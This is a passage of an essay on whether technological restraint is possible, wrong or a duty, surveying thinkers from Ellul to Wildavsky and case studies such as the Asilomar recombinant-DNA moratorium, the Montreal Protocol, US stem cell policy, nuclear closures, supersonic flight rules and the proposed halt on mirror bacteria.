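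Ellul thought governments could not help, because a state that interfered with a technique for moral or sentimental reasons would have no effect or a bad one, and any effective interference would be another technique. His translator, John Wilkinson, asked the question this raises: if only a massive technical intervention can turn technology aside, how can anyone be sure that it won't be one more technical scheme, and probably a catastrophic one?

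The book's main text and its foreword of January 1964 differ on whether this leaves room for restraint. In the main text Ellul says that it is "too late to set limits" to technique. In the foreword he denies being a fatalist and compares himself to a doctor who predicts the course of a disease. He names three things that could prove him wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who understand the threat and resolve to assert their freedom. He asks each reader to look for ways to resist at work and at home.

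The foreword makes Ellul's position more humane but less coherent. He still held that the acts of individuals have no influence "here and now" on social or economic mechanisms. If so, it is hard to see how a large number of individuals could change the course of society unless they acted together through something like a party or a law. He had already dismissed those as ineffective or as more technique.

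Two dozen experts discussed Ellul's ideas at a conference in Santa Barbara in March 1962. Matlack (2014) writes in *Confronting the Technological Society* that Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature, agreed with much of Ellul's writing but complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's notion of technique was too broad.

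Piel's complaint can be taken further. Whether a method is efficient depends on its purpose and on which drawbacks count. The fastest airliner is not the cheapest or the quietest, so someone has to decide how much speed, price and noise matter before there can be one best way. The US Congress made such a decision in 1971, when it stopped funding a supersonic airliner, partly because of the noise. Ellul could reply that accountants and acoustic engineers had settled the matter, so technique had still determined the outcome. But if technique explains both building the aircraft and cancelling it, the theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other, and it cannot show that restraint is impossible.

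Ellul's own evidence also counts against him. He described companies that bought patents on new machines to keep them out of use, and a large English glassworks whose machines were bought and destroyed in 1933. These were successful restraints, though selfish ones. He expected technical progress to destroy capitalism because capitalism obstructed it, but capitalism survived and companies still shelve inventions.

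In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner shared Ellul's sense that technology was out of control but looked for the cause in politics. He argued that people drift into dependence on large technical systems without ever deciding to, and then adjust their aims to suit the systems. He tentatively suggested disconnecting some systems for a time to find out how much people needed them. The purpose of such a moratorium would be to learn about society rather than to make the technology safe.

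### Mumford's two kinds of technics

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, also feared that people were losing control, but he thought they could choose between two kinds of technology, which he believed had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) used "technics" to mean tools and the way people organise their use.

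Democratic technics is small in scale and relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. The farmer or craftsman directs it even when using a machine. It is fairly weak but adapts well and recovers quickly. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers and soldiers. It could build pyramids and feed cities, but it depended on people who might disobey, and it fell apart if the chain of command broke. Mumford thought automation had removed this weakness. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age" and thought even they were trapped in the system they served.

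He asked why people who prized democracy had accepted this, and answered that modern technics offers them "a magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities once available only to a few. In return, they must want only what the system provides and take it in the amounts it requires.

Mumford wanted to cut "the whole system back" to a point where people could again intervene in it and choose other ways of living, rather than ban particular inventions. He would gladly have accepted fewer goods in return. He gave modest examples, such as planners redesigning cities for walking and hospitals giving mothers more control over childbirth. He also liked the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control when his capsule's automatic system went wrong.

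An admirer of modern industry would answer that the bribe is worth taking. Mumford did not deny that the goods were real, and some, such as the mass-produced antibiotics that save children from infections, matter more than gadgets. The division is also less tidy than he suggests. He praised the pottery of fifth-century Athens as unmarked by any slave-driver, but Athenian workshops used slaves, so small-scale production does not guarantee freedom. The New York Review of Books complained of Mumford's taste for "ponderous slogan" but found the argument of his later work elaborate and often sensible.

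The difficulty is deciding who would do the cutting. A central authority would need the sort of power that Mumford feared. Towns and households could redesign streets and maternity wards themselves, but they could do little about nuclear weapons. His approach suits technologies that people can give up locally without worrying about what a rival does.

### Medawar on the hope of progress

By the end of the 1960s, such pessimism was common enough to provoke Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that helped explain organ transplants. In 1969 he was president of the British Association, whose presidents had spent years answering the Bishop of Ripon. He took the title of his address, "On 'The Effecting of All Things Possible'", from Francis Bacon, and reprinted the address in his book *The Hope of Progress* (1972).

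Medawar compared his own time with the early seventeenth century, when many educated people believed that the world was old and in decline. Bacon and his followers replaced this with the belief that people could improve their condition by their own efforts. Medawar thought human beings were still beginners and that this was a reason to expect them to do better. "To deride the hope of progress is the ultimate fatuity", he said, though he did not promise that people would reach a perfect state or solve any problem for good. He regarded technology's damage to the environment as a technical problem that technology would go on solving.

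Medawar's defence is better than that of Sir Arthur Keith, who told the bishop that nothing can rest. Medawar gave a reason for carrying on, which was that people who give up hope of a remedy will not look for one, and the problem will remain. The record of medicine supported him. He also rejected the belief that science would create a utopia. In *Advice to a Young Scientist* (1979), he used the term "scientific meliorism" for the more modest view that people can improve the world by sensible action.

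But Medawar was attacking despair, and a person can favour restraint without despairing. Someone may want to delay a dangerous experiment because they expect people to learn how to do it safely. Treating pollution as a technical problem also overlooks the need for laws, since engineers may know how to clean a factory's smoke years before a law makes the owner pay for it.

### Jonas and the duty to preserve human life

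Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, gave the fullest argument that restraint can be a duty. He published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He observed that earlier moral philosophers had written mostly about how people should treat others living nearby in their own time. They did not need to discuss humanity's survival, because nobody could threaten it. Modern technology had given people that power, but their ability to predict its effects had not kept up.

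Jonas proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He argued that it is good for there to be beings who can take responsibility, and that those alive now have a duty to ensure that such beings continue to exist. He did not derive the rule from the rights of future people, since people who do not exist cannot claim anything. His model was the duty to care for a newborn baby, whose helplessness is enough to oblige adults without any contract or exchange.

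To apply the rule, people have to make decisions about effects that they cannot predict. Jonas answered that where the stakes are large enough, they should give more weight to the "prophecy of doom" than to the "prophecy of bliss". He had several reasons:

- Evolution proceeds by small steps and can afford many errors, but technology takes large steps, and there are more ways for a large step to go wrong than right.
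- People are free to decide whether to begin a development, but it then gathers momentum and leaves them less choice about how it continues.
- A person may gamble with his or her own goods, and sometimes with part of what belongs to others, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity.

He made one exception, allowing a leader to risk everything to avert a supreme evil that people could not live with. He did not extend this exception to the pursuit of a supreme good, because people can live without one.

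Jonas's reasoning about gambling is the most persuasive part of his argument, because it does not depend on whether technology usually goes well. Even if a bet has good odds, nobody may have the right to make it on behalf of everyone else. Jonas would therefore have been unmoved by Medawar's list of successes. But his exception for averting a supreme evil is wider than it looks, since both those who wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and those who wanted to renounce it thought they were averting one.

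The main objection is that caution has its own worst cases. If a country gives up nuclear reactors for fear of an accident, it may burn more coal and worsen climate change. If it stops research on dangerous viruses for fear of a leak, it may have no vaccine when a natural epidemic comes. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied this objection to precaution in general. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, and that people think it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

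Jonas has a partial answer. His rule applies only to dangers that threaten human existence or come close to it, so if one course risks extinction and the other only higher prices, the rule clearly favors the second. When both courses carry some risk of extinction, people have to estimate which risk is greater. They also need some idea of how likely a disaster must be before it counts, since it is possible to imagine almost anything leading to one. Jonas hoped his rule would spare people such calculations, but it only reduces how often they need them.

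Jonas was also unsure who would enforce it. In the same book he considered whether an autocratic government might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy, an idea whose danger Mumford would have recognised.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Jonas wanted people to act on early warnings, but David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, thought such warnings would seldom be good enough. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the "dilemma of control". People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is expensive and slow.

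American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Car makers then designed engines that needed it, and refineries arranged their work around it. When governments decided in the 1970s to remove the lead, they had to wait for manufacturers to change both the fuel and the cars. The last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles stopped only in 2021.

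Many people respond to the dilemma by trying to forecast better. Collingridge considered this hopeless, because the social effects of a technology depend on too many things that nobody can know in advance. He proposed to deal with the other half of the problem and keep technologies easy to change after people have adopted them. Decision-makers should assume that they will make mistakes, and prefer options with these features:

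- they can find out cheaply and soon that something has gone wrong;
- they can put it right quickly;
- the mistake costs little in the meantime.

Collingridge advised paying something extra for the ability to change course. A power company that needs ten years to build a large reactor must forecast the demand for electricity ten years ahead, and it wastes most of the money if the forecast is wrong. A company that can build a small gas-fired plant in two years can wait, and then build another if it needs one. The large reactor might produce cheaper electricity if every forecast came true.

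Collingridge's test supplies much of what von Neumann left out in 1955 when he recommended a long sequence of small, correct decisions. Collingridge required only that the decisions be correctable. His test also identifies what is wrong with Wiener's automatic war machine, whose mistakes could not be corrected quickly enough. A government that followed Collingridge would restrain some technologies because they were hard to reverse, even if no one had shown them to be harmful.

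The remedy still requires someone to predict whether a technology will be easy to reverse, and inventors are often wrong about that too. A technology that works well attracts users who come to depend on it, however flexible it was at first. Rivals in an arms race may also choose the option that commits them soonest. Early control can fail even when the danger is known. Several workers died of lead poisoning while making the petrol additive in 1924, and doctors warned of the danger to the public the next year, but the companies carried on. People had much of the knowledge while change was still easy, but lacked the will or the power to use it.

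### Wildavsky and safety by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, shared Collingridge's distrust of forecasts but drew a conclusion much less favorable to restraint. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked the demand that the makers of a new technology prove it safe before anyone may use it. He called this "trial without error". In his view people discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a society that forbids the trials will not learn what is safe.

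He also argued that the same things bring both benefits and dangers. Jogging raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. A regulator who considered only the risk during the run would ban jogging and cause more deaths. Likewise, officials who reject a new drug because it harms some patients may overlook those it would have saved, because the harmed patients can complain and nobody knows who the others are.

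An invented example shows how a strict demand for safety can lead to more deaths. Suppose an existing treatment kills 100 people a year. A new one has a 90 per cent chance of killing only 20 a year, and a 10 per cent chance of killing 200. If a rule requires proof that the new treatment is safer before doctors can use it, and that proof never comes, 1,000 people will die over ten years. If doctors adopt the new treatment and go back to the old one after a year if it proves worse, the expected number of deaths is about 290. Even if they never go back, it is only 380. The example assumes that no safer test could settle the question beforehand.

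Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing particular dangers in advance, from resilience, which means keeping the ability to cope with whatever happens. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, and he thought growth was the main source of these. He argued that because richer societies tend to be healthier, a regulation that makes people poorer may also make them less safe. The link between wealth and health is real but loose, since a country can spend its wealth badly, and better health also helps to make countries rich.

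He thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger with some confidence and knew what to do about it. Otherwise he preferred many small trials, so that each mistake would be small. This is a reasonable rule for drugs and for most machines. The strep A vaccines that American officials kept out of human trials for decades are the kind of case he had in mind.

Trial and error is a poor rule when a single error could be final. Haldane's hope that people would learn from disasters has the same weakness. A richer society is no more resilient to extinction than a poorer one. Wildavsky could answer that people who predict such disasters have often been wrong, and that refusing a technology may leave people without the means to survive a different disaster. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to examine a prediction of catastrophe carefully, but they don't justify testing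 the prediction by going ahead with the technology.

### Who thought restraint impossible, wrong or a duty

Ellul came closest to calling restraint impossible, though from 1964 he allowed that enough determined people might prove him wrong. Wiener also doubted that whole fields of science could be restrained, but he thought individuals should refuse work they believed would do harm. Samuel did not discuss restraint in his replies to Wiener, but he denied the danger that might have justified it and thought those who spread the alarm were doing science and civilisation a disservice.

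Medawar and Wildavsky come closest to saying that restraint is wrong. Medawar saw it as a failure of spirit, because people who stop hoping for improvement will not bring it about. Wildavsky objected that restraint would lead to more deaths, and evidence could in principle have changed his mind in a particular case. Neither argued for keeping a technology after it had proved harmful.

Jonas thought restraint was a duty to people who do not yet exist, whenever a technology puts human existence at stake. Mumford thought living people owed it to themselves, because they could not govern their own lives without it. Collingridge, unlike the others, would have restrained a technology mainly because it was hard to correct. By his principles, Wildavsky's small trials are sound where people can recover from a mistake, and Jonas's refusal to gamble with humanity is sound where they cannot.

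## What happened to technologies that were restrained, 1974 to 2026

### Technologies that people gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, lists more than twenty technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including several that their contemporaries considered inevitable. His list is evidence against Ellul's view that people could not hold back an efficient technique for long.

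Some delays lasted for centuries. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The abandoned technologies include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

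Maas found several motives for restraint. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear aircraft. Quarrels among officials delayed India's bomb and the first Soviet long-range missiles. Treaty commitments and worries about risk led the United States to drop various exotic ways of delivering nuclear weapons. In a few cases decision-makers seem to have been swayed by moral concern, public pressure or their country's reputation. Maas thinks these cases matter most, because campaigners and lawyers can influence opinion and treaties but cannot make a technology unworkable.

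Not everything in the catalogue was deliberately restrained. People went without the flying shuttle because they hadn't thought of it. The United States put Project Westford's copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals, then lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. The Americans stopped seeding clouds in Vietnam five years before the ENMOD treaty opened for signature, although Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control of that era.

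A sceptic could say that governments mostly gave up useless technologies, which saved money and required no self-denial. Smaller bombs could destroy nearly all the targets that Teller's proposed bomb could. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and ordinary bombers could refuel in the air.

Maas accepts that this explains some cases, but he thinks people apply the explanation too freely. People remember arms races and broken treaties better than weapons that were never built. When they do hear of an unbuilt weapon, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. This bias probably exists, but Maas's catalogue is also biased. He looked for cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts, so the catalogue can show that restraint happens but not how often it succeeds.

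The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the strongest evidence that governments will give up a valuable technology. Nuclear weapons work, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all had the skills to pursue them and a powerful neighbour to fear. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. However, these countries had other ways to feel safe or strong reasons to please an ally. The United States protected South Korea and pressed it to stop, and the threats that South Africa's government had feared were receding. Governments usually gave up nuclear weapons when they could get some of the same benefits in other ways.

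Maas doubted that AI would be as easy to restrain. Past projects were easier to stop when they needed many years of work before they earned anything, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thought AI had these features weakly or not at all, and that it also lacked much of what had made bans on weapons possible. He recommended studying restraint as a backup but did not say that people should adopt it.

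### Recombinant DNA

The best-known moratorium in science began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a fairly simple way to move genes into bacteria, so dozens of laboratories would soon be able to run similar experiments.

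In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have defied it openly.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger. These were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, including those with genes from the most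 dangerous microbes, remained off limits.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment and prohibited six classes of experiment, but they applied only to scientists who received federal money. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought the rules were too lax and suspended the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

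Scientists then used the delay to find out whether the danger was real. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause an epidemic. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tried one of the feared experiments in a high-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria transmitted the infection far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments required only ordinary laboratory care.

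Nobody has measured the harm this episode did to research as carefully as economists have measured the effects of some later restraints, but the race to make human insulin gives some idea of it. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because work with human DNA required the strictest containment. The trip failed when the team cloned a rat gene by mistake. Genentech, a new company, avoided the problem by making the human gene chemically, and got bacteria to produce insulin that same year. American regulators approved the drug in 1982, eight years after Berg's letter. The rules inconvenienced some scientists and affected which methods they used, but seem unlikely to have held the field back by more than a year or two.

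James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and thought the fears had been foolish. As far as anyone knows, the experiments have not made the public ill. But Watson could not have known in 1974 that they would be safe, and his later confidence was justified partly by tests done after the letter. A short delay that produces missing evidence can be worthwhile even when the evidence is reassuring.

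The moratorium worked among people who shared its purpose. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly setting up a programme to use the same techniques in biological weapons, despite having signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

In the same summer as Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this target with a complete ban. Within a decade of the treaty, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

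One popular explanation for this success is that the chemical companies already had substitutes, so the treaty required little of them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by examining when research on the substitutes took place. Dugoua counted how many American patents and scientific articles each year mentioned 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had identified as the best replacements for CFCs. The study compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals, all air pollutants with similar uses but no connection to ozone.

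Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. Dugoua also used a stricter method, in which the comparison chemicals are weighted to best match the substitutes' history before the treaty, and found increases of about 135 per cent in patents and 180 per cent in articles. The estimates differ considerably, but both methods show a large effect.

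Dugoua then considered whether companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret. If so, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors could, as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Instead, patenting rose gradually, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. Consumer pressure does not explain the increase either, since patents rose about as much for molecules not used in household products.

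Chemists had known of most CFC substitutes for decades, but they didn't know how poisonous the molecules were, how they behaved in a compressor, or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Firms could make some cuts easily by recycling CFCs or wasting less of them. The 1978 US ban on CFCs in most spray cans led to little research because a pump could replace the gas. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was harder, and the treaty gave companies a reason to do the expensive work they had put off.

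In economists' standard models of environmental treaties, countries sign only when the cost is low, so a treaty achieves little they would not have done anyway. Dugoua argues that a modest target forces companies to innovate, which makes a stricter target cheap enough for governments to accept. This works only if the targets are binding. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade in products made with those chemicals, so a country could not profit much by refusing to join.

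Counting mentions of a molecule doesn't show how useful the research was, though the results held when Dugoua gave more weight to frequently cited documents. The comparison is also imperfect, because Congress tightened the rules on hazardous air pollutants in 1990, which may have affected research on them too. Hydrofluorocarbons, which were among the substitutes, don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them as well. Still, the ozone layer is recovering. In this case a prohibition increased invention in the field it restricted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prohibitions prevent progress.

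### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to repair damaged organs. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining them destroyed the embryo, which many Americans considered the taking of a human life. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for that work.

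Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what this did to American research. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and tracked all later papers that cited them. To allow for the general spread of science to other countries, they did the same for about fifty papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research. The researchers then compared how the American share of follow-on research changed in each field, to see whether it fell further for stem cells.

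It did at first, and then most of the gap closed:

| Period | American follow-on research, compared with what the control field would predict |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 per cent lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59 per cent lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29 per cent lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and papers take six months to a year to appear, so it can have had little effect on the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put pending grant applications on hold. They concede that uncertainty may also explain part of the later decline. The result was similar when they used ordinary papers from the same journals as the control. It was weaker when they used papers on other kinds of stem cell, perhaps because the policy indirectly affected that work too, as scientists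 moved into it from embryonic cells.

Most of the recovery came from researchers who had ample funding or collaborators abroad. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities almost caught up after 2003, but those elsewhere still had not fully caught up by 2007. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but fell no further after that. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep privately funded work physically separate from anything the government paid for, and some ran two laboratories.

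The policy therefore delayed research for a few years and shifted it towards rich universities. It is less clear that it achieved what its supporters wanted. It stopped the government from paying for the destruction of embryos for research, which satisfied some supporters who objected to funding it through their taxes. But Americans could still do it with private money, as Douglas Melton's group at Harvard did to create 17 new lines, published in 2004. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and he and Thomson separately did the same with human cells the next year. Yamanaka had wanted to avoid using embryos, but he was not working under American rules, so Bush's policy contributed little to the discovery. President Obama lifted most of the restrictions in March 2009.

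### Nuclear power

Construction of nuclear reactors slowed sharply in most rich countries from the 1970s, although many engineers in the 1960s had expected reactors to produce most of the world's electricity by the end of the century. American regulators authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. Few governments banned reactors outright. More often, regulators added safety requirements, sometimes to half-built plants, until companies stopped ordering reactors.

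The main harm from this restraint is air pollution, because countries that built fewer reactors usually burned more coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that coal and gas would otherwise have generated the same electricity, and multiplied that amount by the number of deaths each fuel causes per unit of electricity. Coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting the Chernobyl accident.

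In a 2017 article on the forgone benefits of nuclear power, Peter Lang estimated how many deaths more reactors would have prevented. He calculated how quickly reactors were getting cheaper and spreading before about 1970, and assumed that both trends had continued until 2015. In that case nuclear power would have cost about a tenth of what it did and would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths. This is best treated as an upper limit, because few technologies keep getting cheaper at their early rate for fifty years, and demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 than planners had expected. High interest rates and bad management also raised costs. Even in France, where the government strongly supported nuclear power, later reactors cost more than earlier ones. Restraint caused some of the slowdown, but nobody has convincingly shown how much.

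Closures are easier to study because they happen on a known date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down almost half of its reactors within months and decided to close the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The first version of their study, in 2019, put the damage at about 1,100 extra deaths and $12 billion a year. Their 2022 version lowered the total cost to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They thought the government would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to consider the closures worthwhile.

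Japan also shut its reactors after Fukushima and imported fuel to replace them, which raised the price of electricity. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less heating in winter and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the large cities they studied, more than they attributed to the accident.

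These studies support Wildavsky's argument that a safety measure can kill people whom nobody counts. They do not show that every reactor safety rule was a mistake, since strict rules may be one reason accidents have been rare. The German estimate is also weak evidence about countries that could replace reactors with wind, solar power or hydroelectricity. Nuclear technology can also help a country build a bomb, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report recognized, so deaths from pollution are not the only thing at stake.

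### Supersonic flight over land

In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would tolerate supersonic aircraft. For six months, military jets produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973, two years after Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

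The European Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and had no successor. The American ban on supersonic flight over land removed the coast-to-coast market and probably made a second generation of supersonic airliners less likely, though nobody has shown that it prevented one. Concorde also burned a great deal of fuel and carried only about a hundred people. Airlines could fly supersonically over the oceans throughout this period, but only British Airways and Air France ever ran a regular Concorde service of their own.

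A clearer fault of the rule is that it limited speed when the public's complaint was about noise. Flying fast without a loud boom would still have been illegal, so companies had little reason to look for a way to do it. A limit on noise would have protected people on the ground equally well and rewarded quieter designs, much as the Montreal Protocol rewarded substitutes for CFCs.

The government is now moving to a rule of that kind. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The FAA issued a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Under the proposal, an airline could fly supersonically over land if it showed that the boom would raise air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.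 Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times as strong.

Aircraft can meet this limit through an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so if an aircraft flies high and only a little faster than sound, its shock wave bends upwards before it reaches anyone. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small jet in 2025. NASA is testing an aircraft shaped to turn the boom into a soft thump, which might allow higher speeds.

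In its proposal, the FAA calls the 1973 prohibition "outdated and unnecessary", citing better technology and renewed commercial interest. The public could comment until 17 August 2026. A second rule would limit noise during take-off, landing and supersonic cruising, and the FAA aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to its *Supersonic Flight* page. The executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027, and Congress has been considering a bill on the same subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA proposes new framework for supersonic overland flight*. Until the proposed rule takes effect, civil aircraft need special permission to break the sound barrier over the United States, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FAA can grant this only for certain kinds of research and testing.

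### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things differ in shape from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of both, but nobody has built a mirror bacterium, a whole organism made of such reversed molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. The group included two Nobel laureates and biologists who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. In a technical report of about 300 pages, they argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep natural bacteria in check would have the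 same difficulty. If the organism escaped and found enough food, it might infect people, animals and plants and keep spreading. The scientists thought building one would take at least ten years.

Some doubt that a mirror bacterium could feed itself, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that an engineer could enable the organism to digest ordinary sugars. Their evidence has to be indirect, because the only complete test would be to make the organism they want to prevent. But researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce.

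The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the signatories, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

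Scientists discussed the warning at a meeting in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and later at conferences in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's committee on bioethics recommended a precautionary moratorium the same year. There is fairly wide agreement that nobody should build a mirror organism, but less on where research should stop before that point. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It would let chemists produce long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a living mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's group in China made a mirror enzyme that can produce the ribosome's main RNA components. Some researchers in the field think it is too early to restrict such work when the danger is decades away.

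Collingridge's dilemma suggests the opposite, since restraint is easier early on. No company sells mirror bacteria, few laboratories have the skills to work on them, and chemistry can provide their main benefits without a living organism. Early restraint usually suffers from ignorance of the harm, but in this case waiting for experience could be disastrous. The campaign has not yet faced a hard test, because nobody can build mirror bacteria yet. The commitment not to build them will mean more if it lasts until someone can.

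### Why some restraints cost more than others

The cases differ in whether people had a substitute, how narrow the restriction was, what would end it, and whether the feared harm was real.

| Technology | Substitute | Target | End condition | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Safer strains and sealed laboratories | Narrow: particular experiments | A conference, then revision as evidence came in | Did not appear |
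| CFCs | Known on paper, developed after the treaty | Narrow: named chemicals | None; a permanent phase-out | Real and serious |
| Embryonic stem cells | Private and foreign money; later, reprogrammed cells | Narrow: federal money for new cell lines | None; a new president changed the policy | A moral dispute |
| Nuclear power | Mostly coal and gas | Broad: a whole industry | Usually none | Real, but smaller than the harm from coal |
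| Supersonic flight | Slower aircraft | Broad: all civil flights over land | None | Real, but a nuisance |
| Mirror life | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Fairly narrow: whole organisms | Compelling evidence of safety | Unknown |

Substitutes seem to explain most of the difference in how burdensome these restraints were. People could tolerate the restraint on CFCs because they could still keep their food cold. The German closures were burdensome because the replacement was worse for health than the reactors, and harm to health was what had worried people. A substitute can also defeat a restraint, as private money did for those who wanted to protect embryos. A good substitute has to avoid the harm that prompted the restraint, but the ozone case shows that it need not be ready when the restriction begins.

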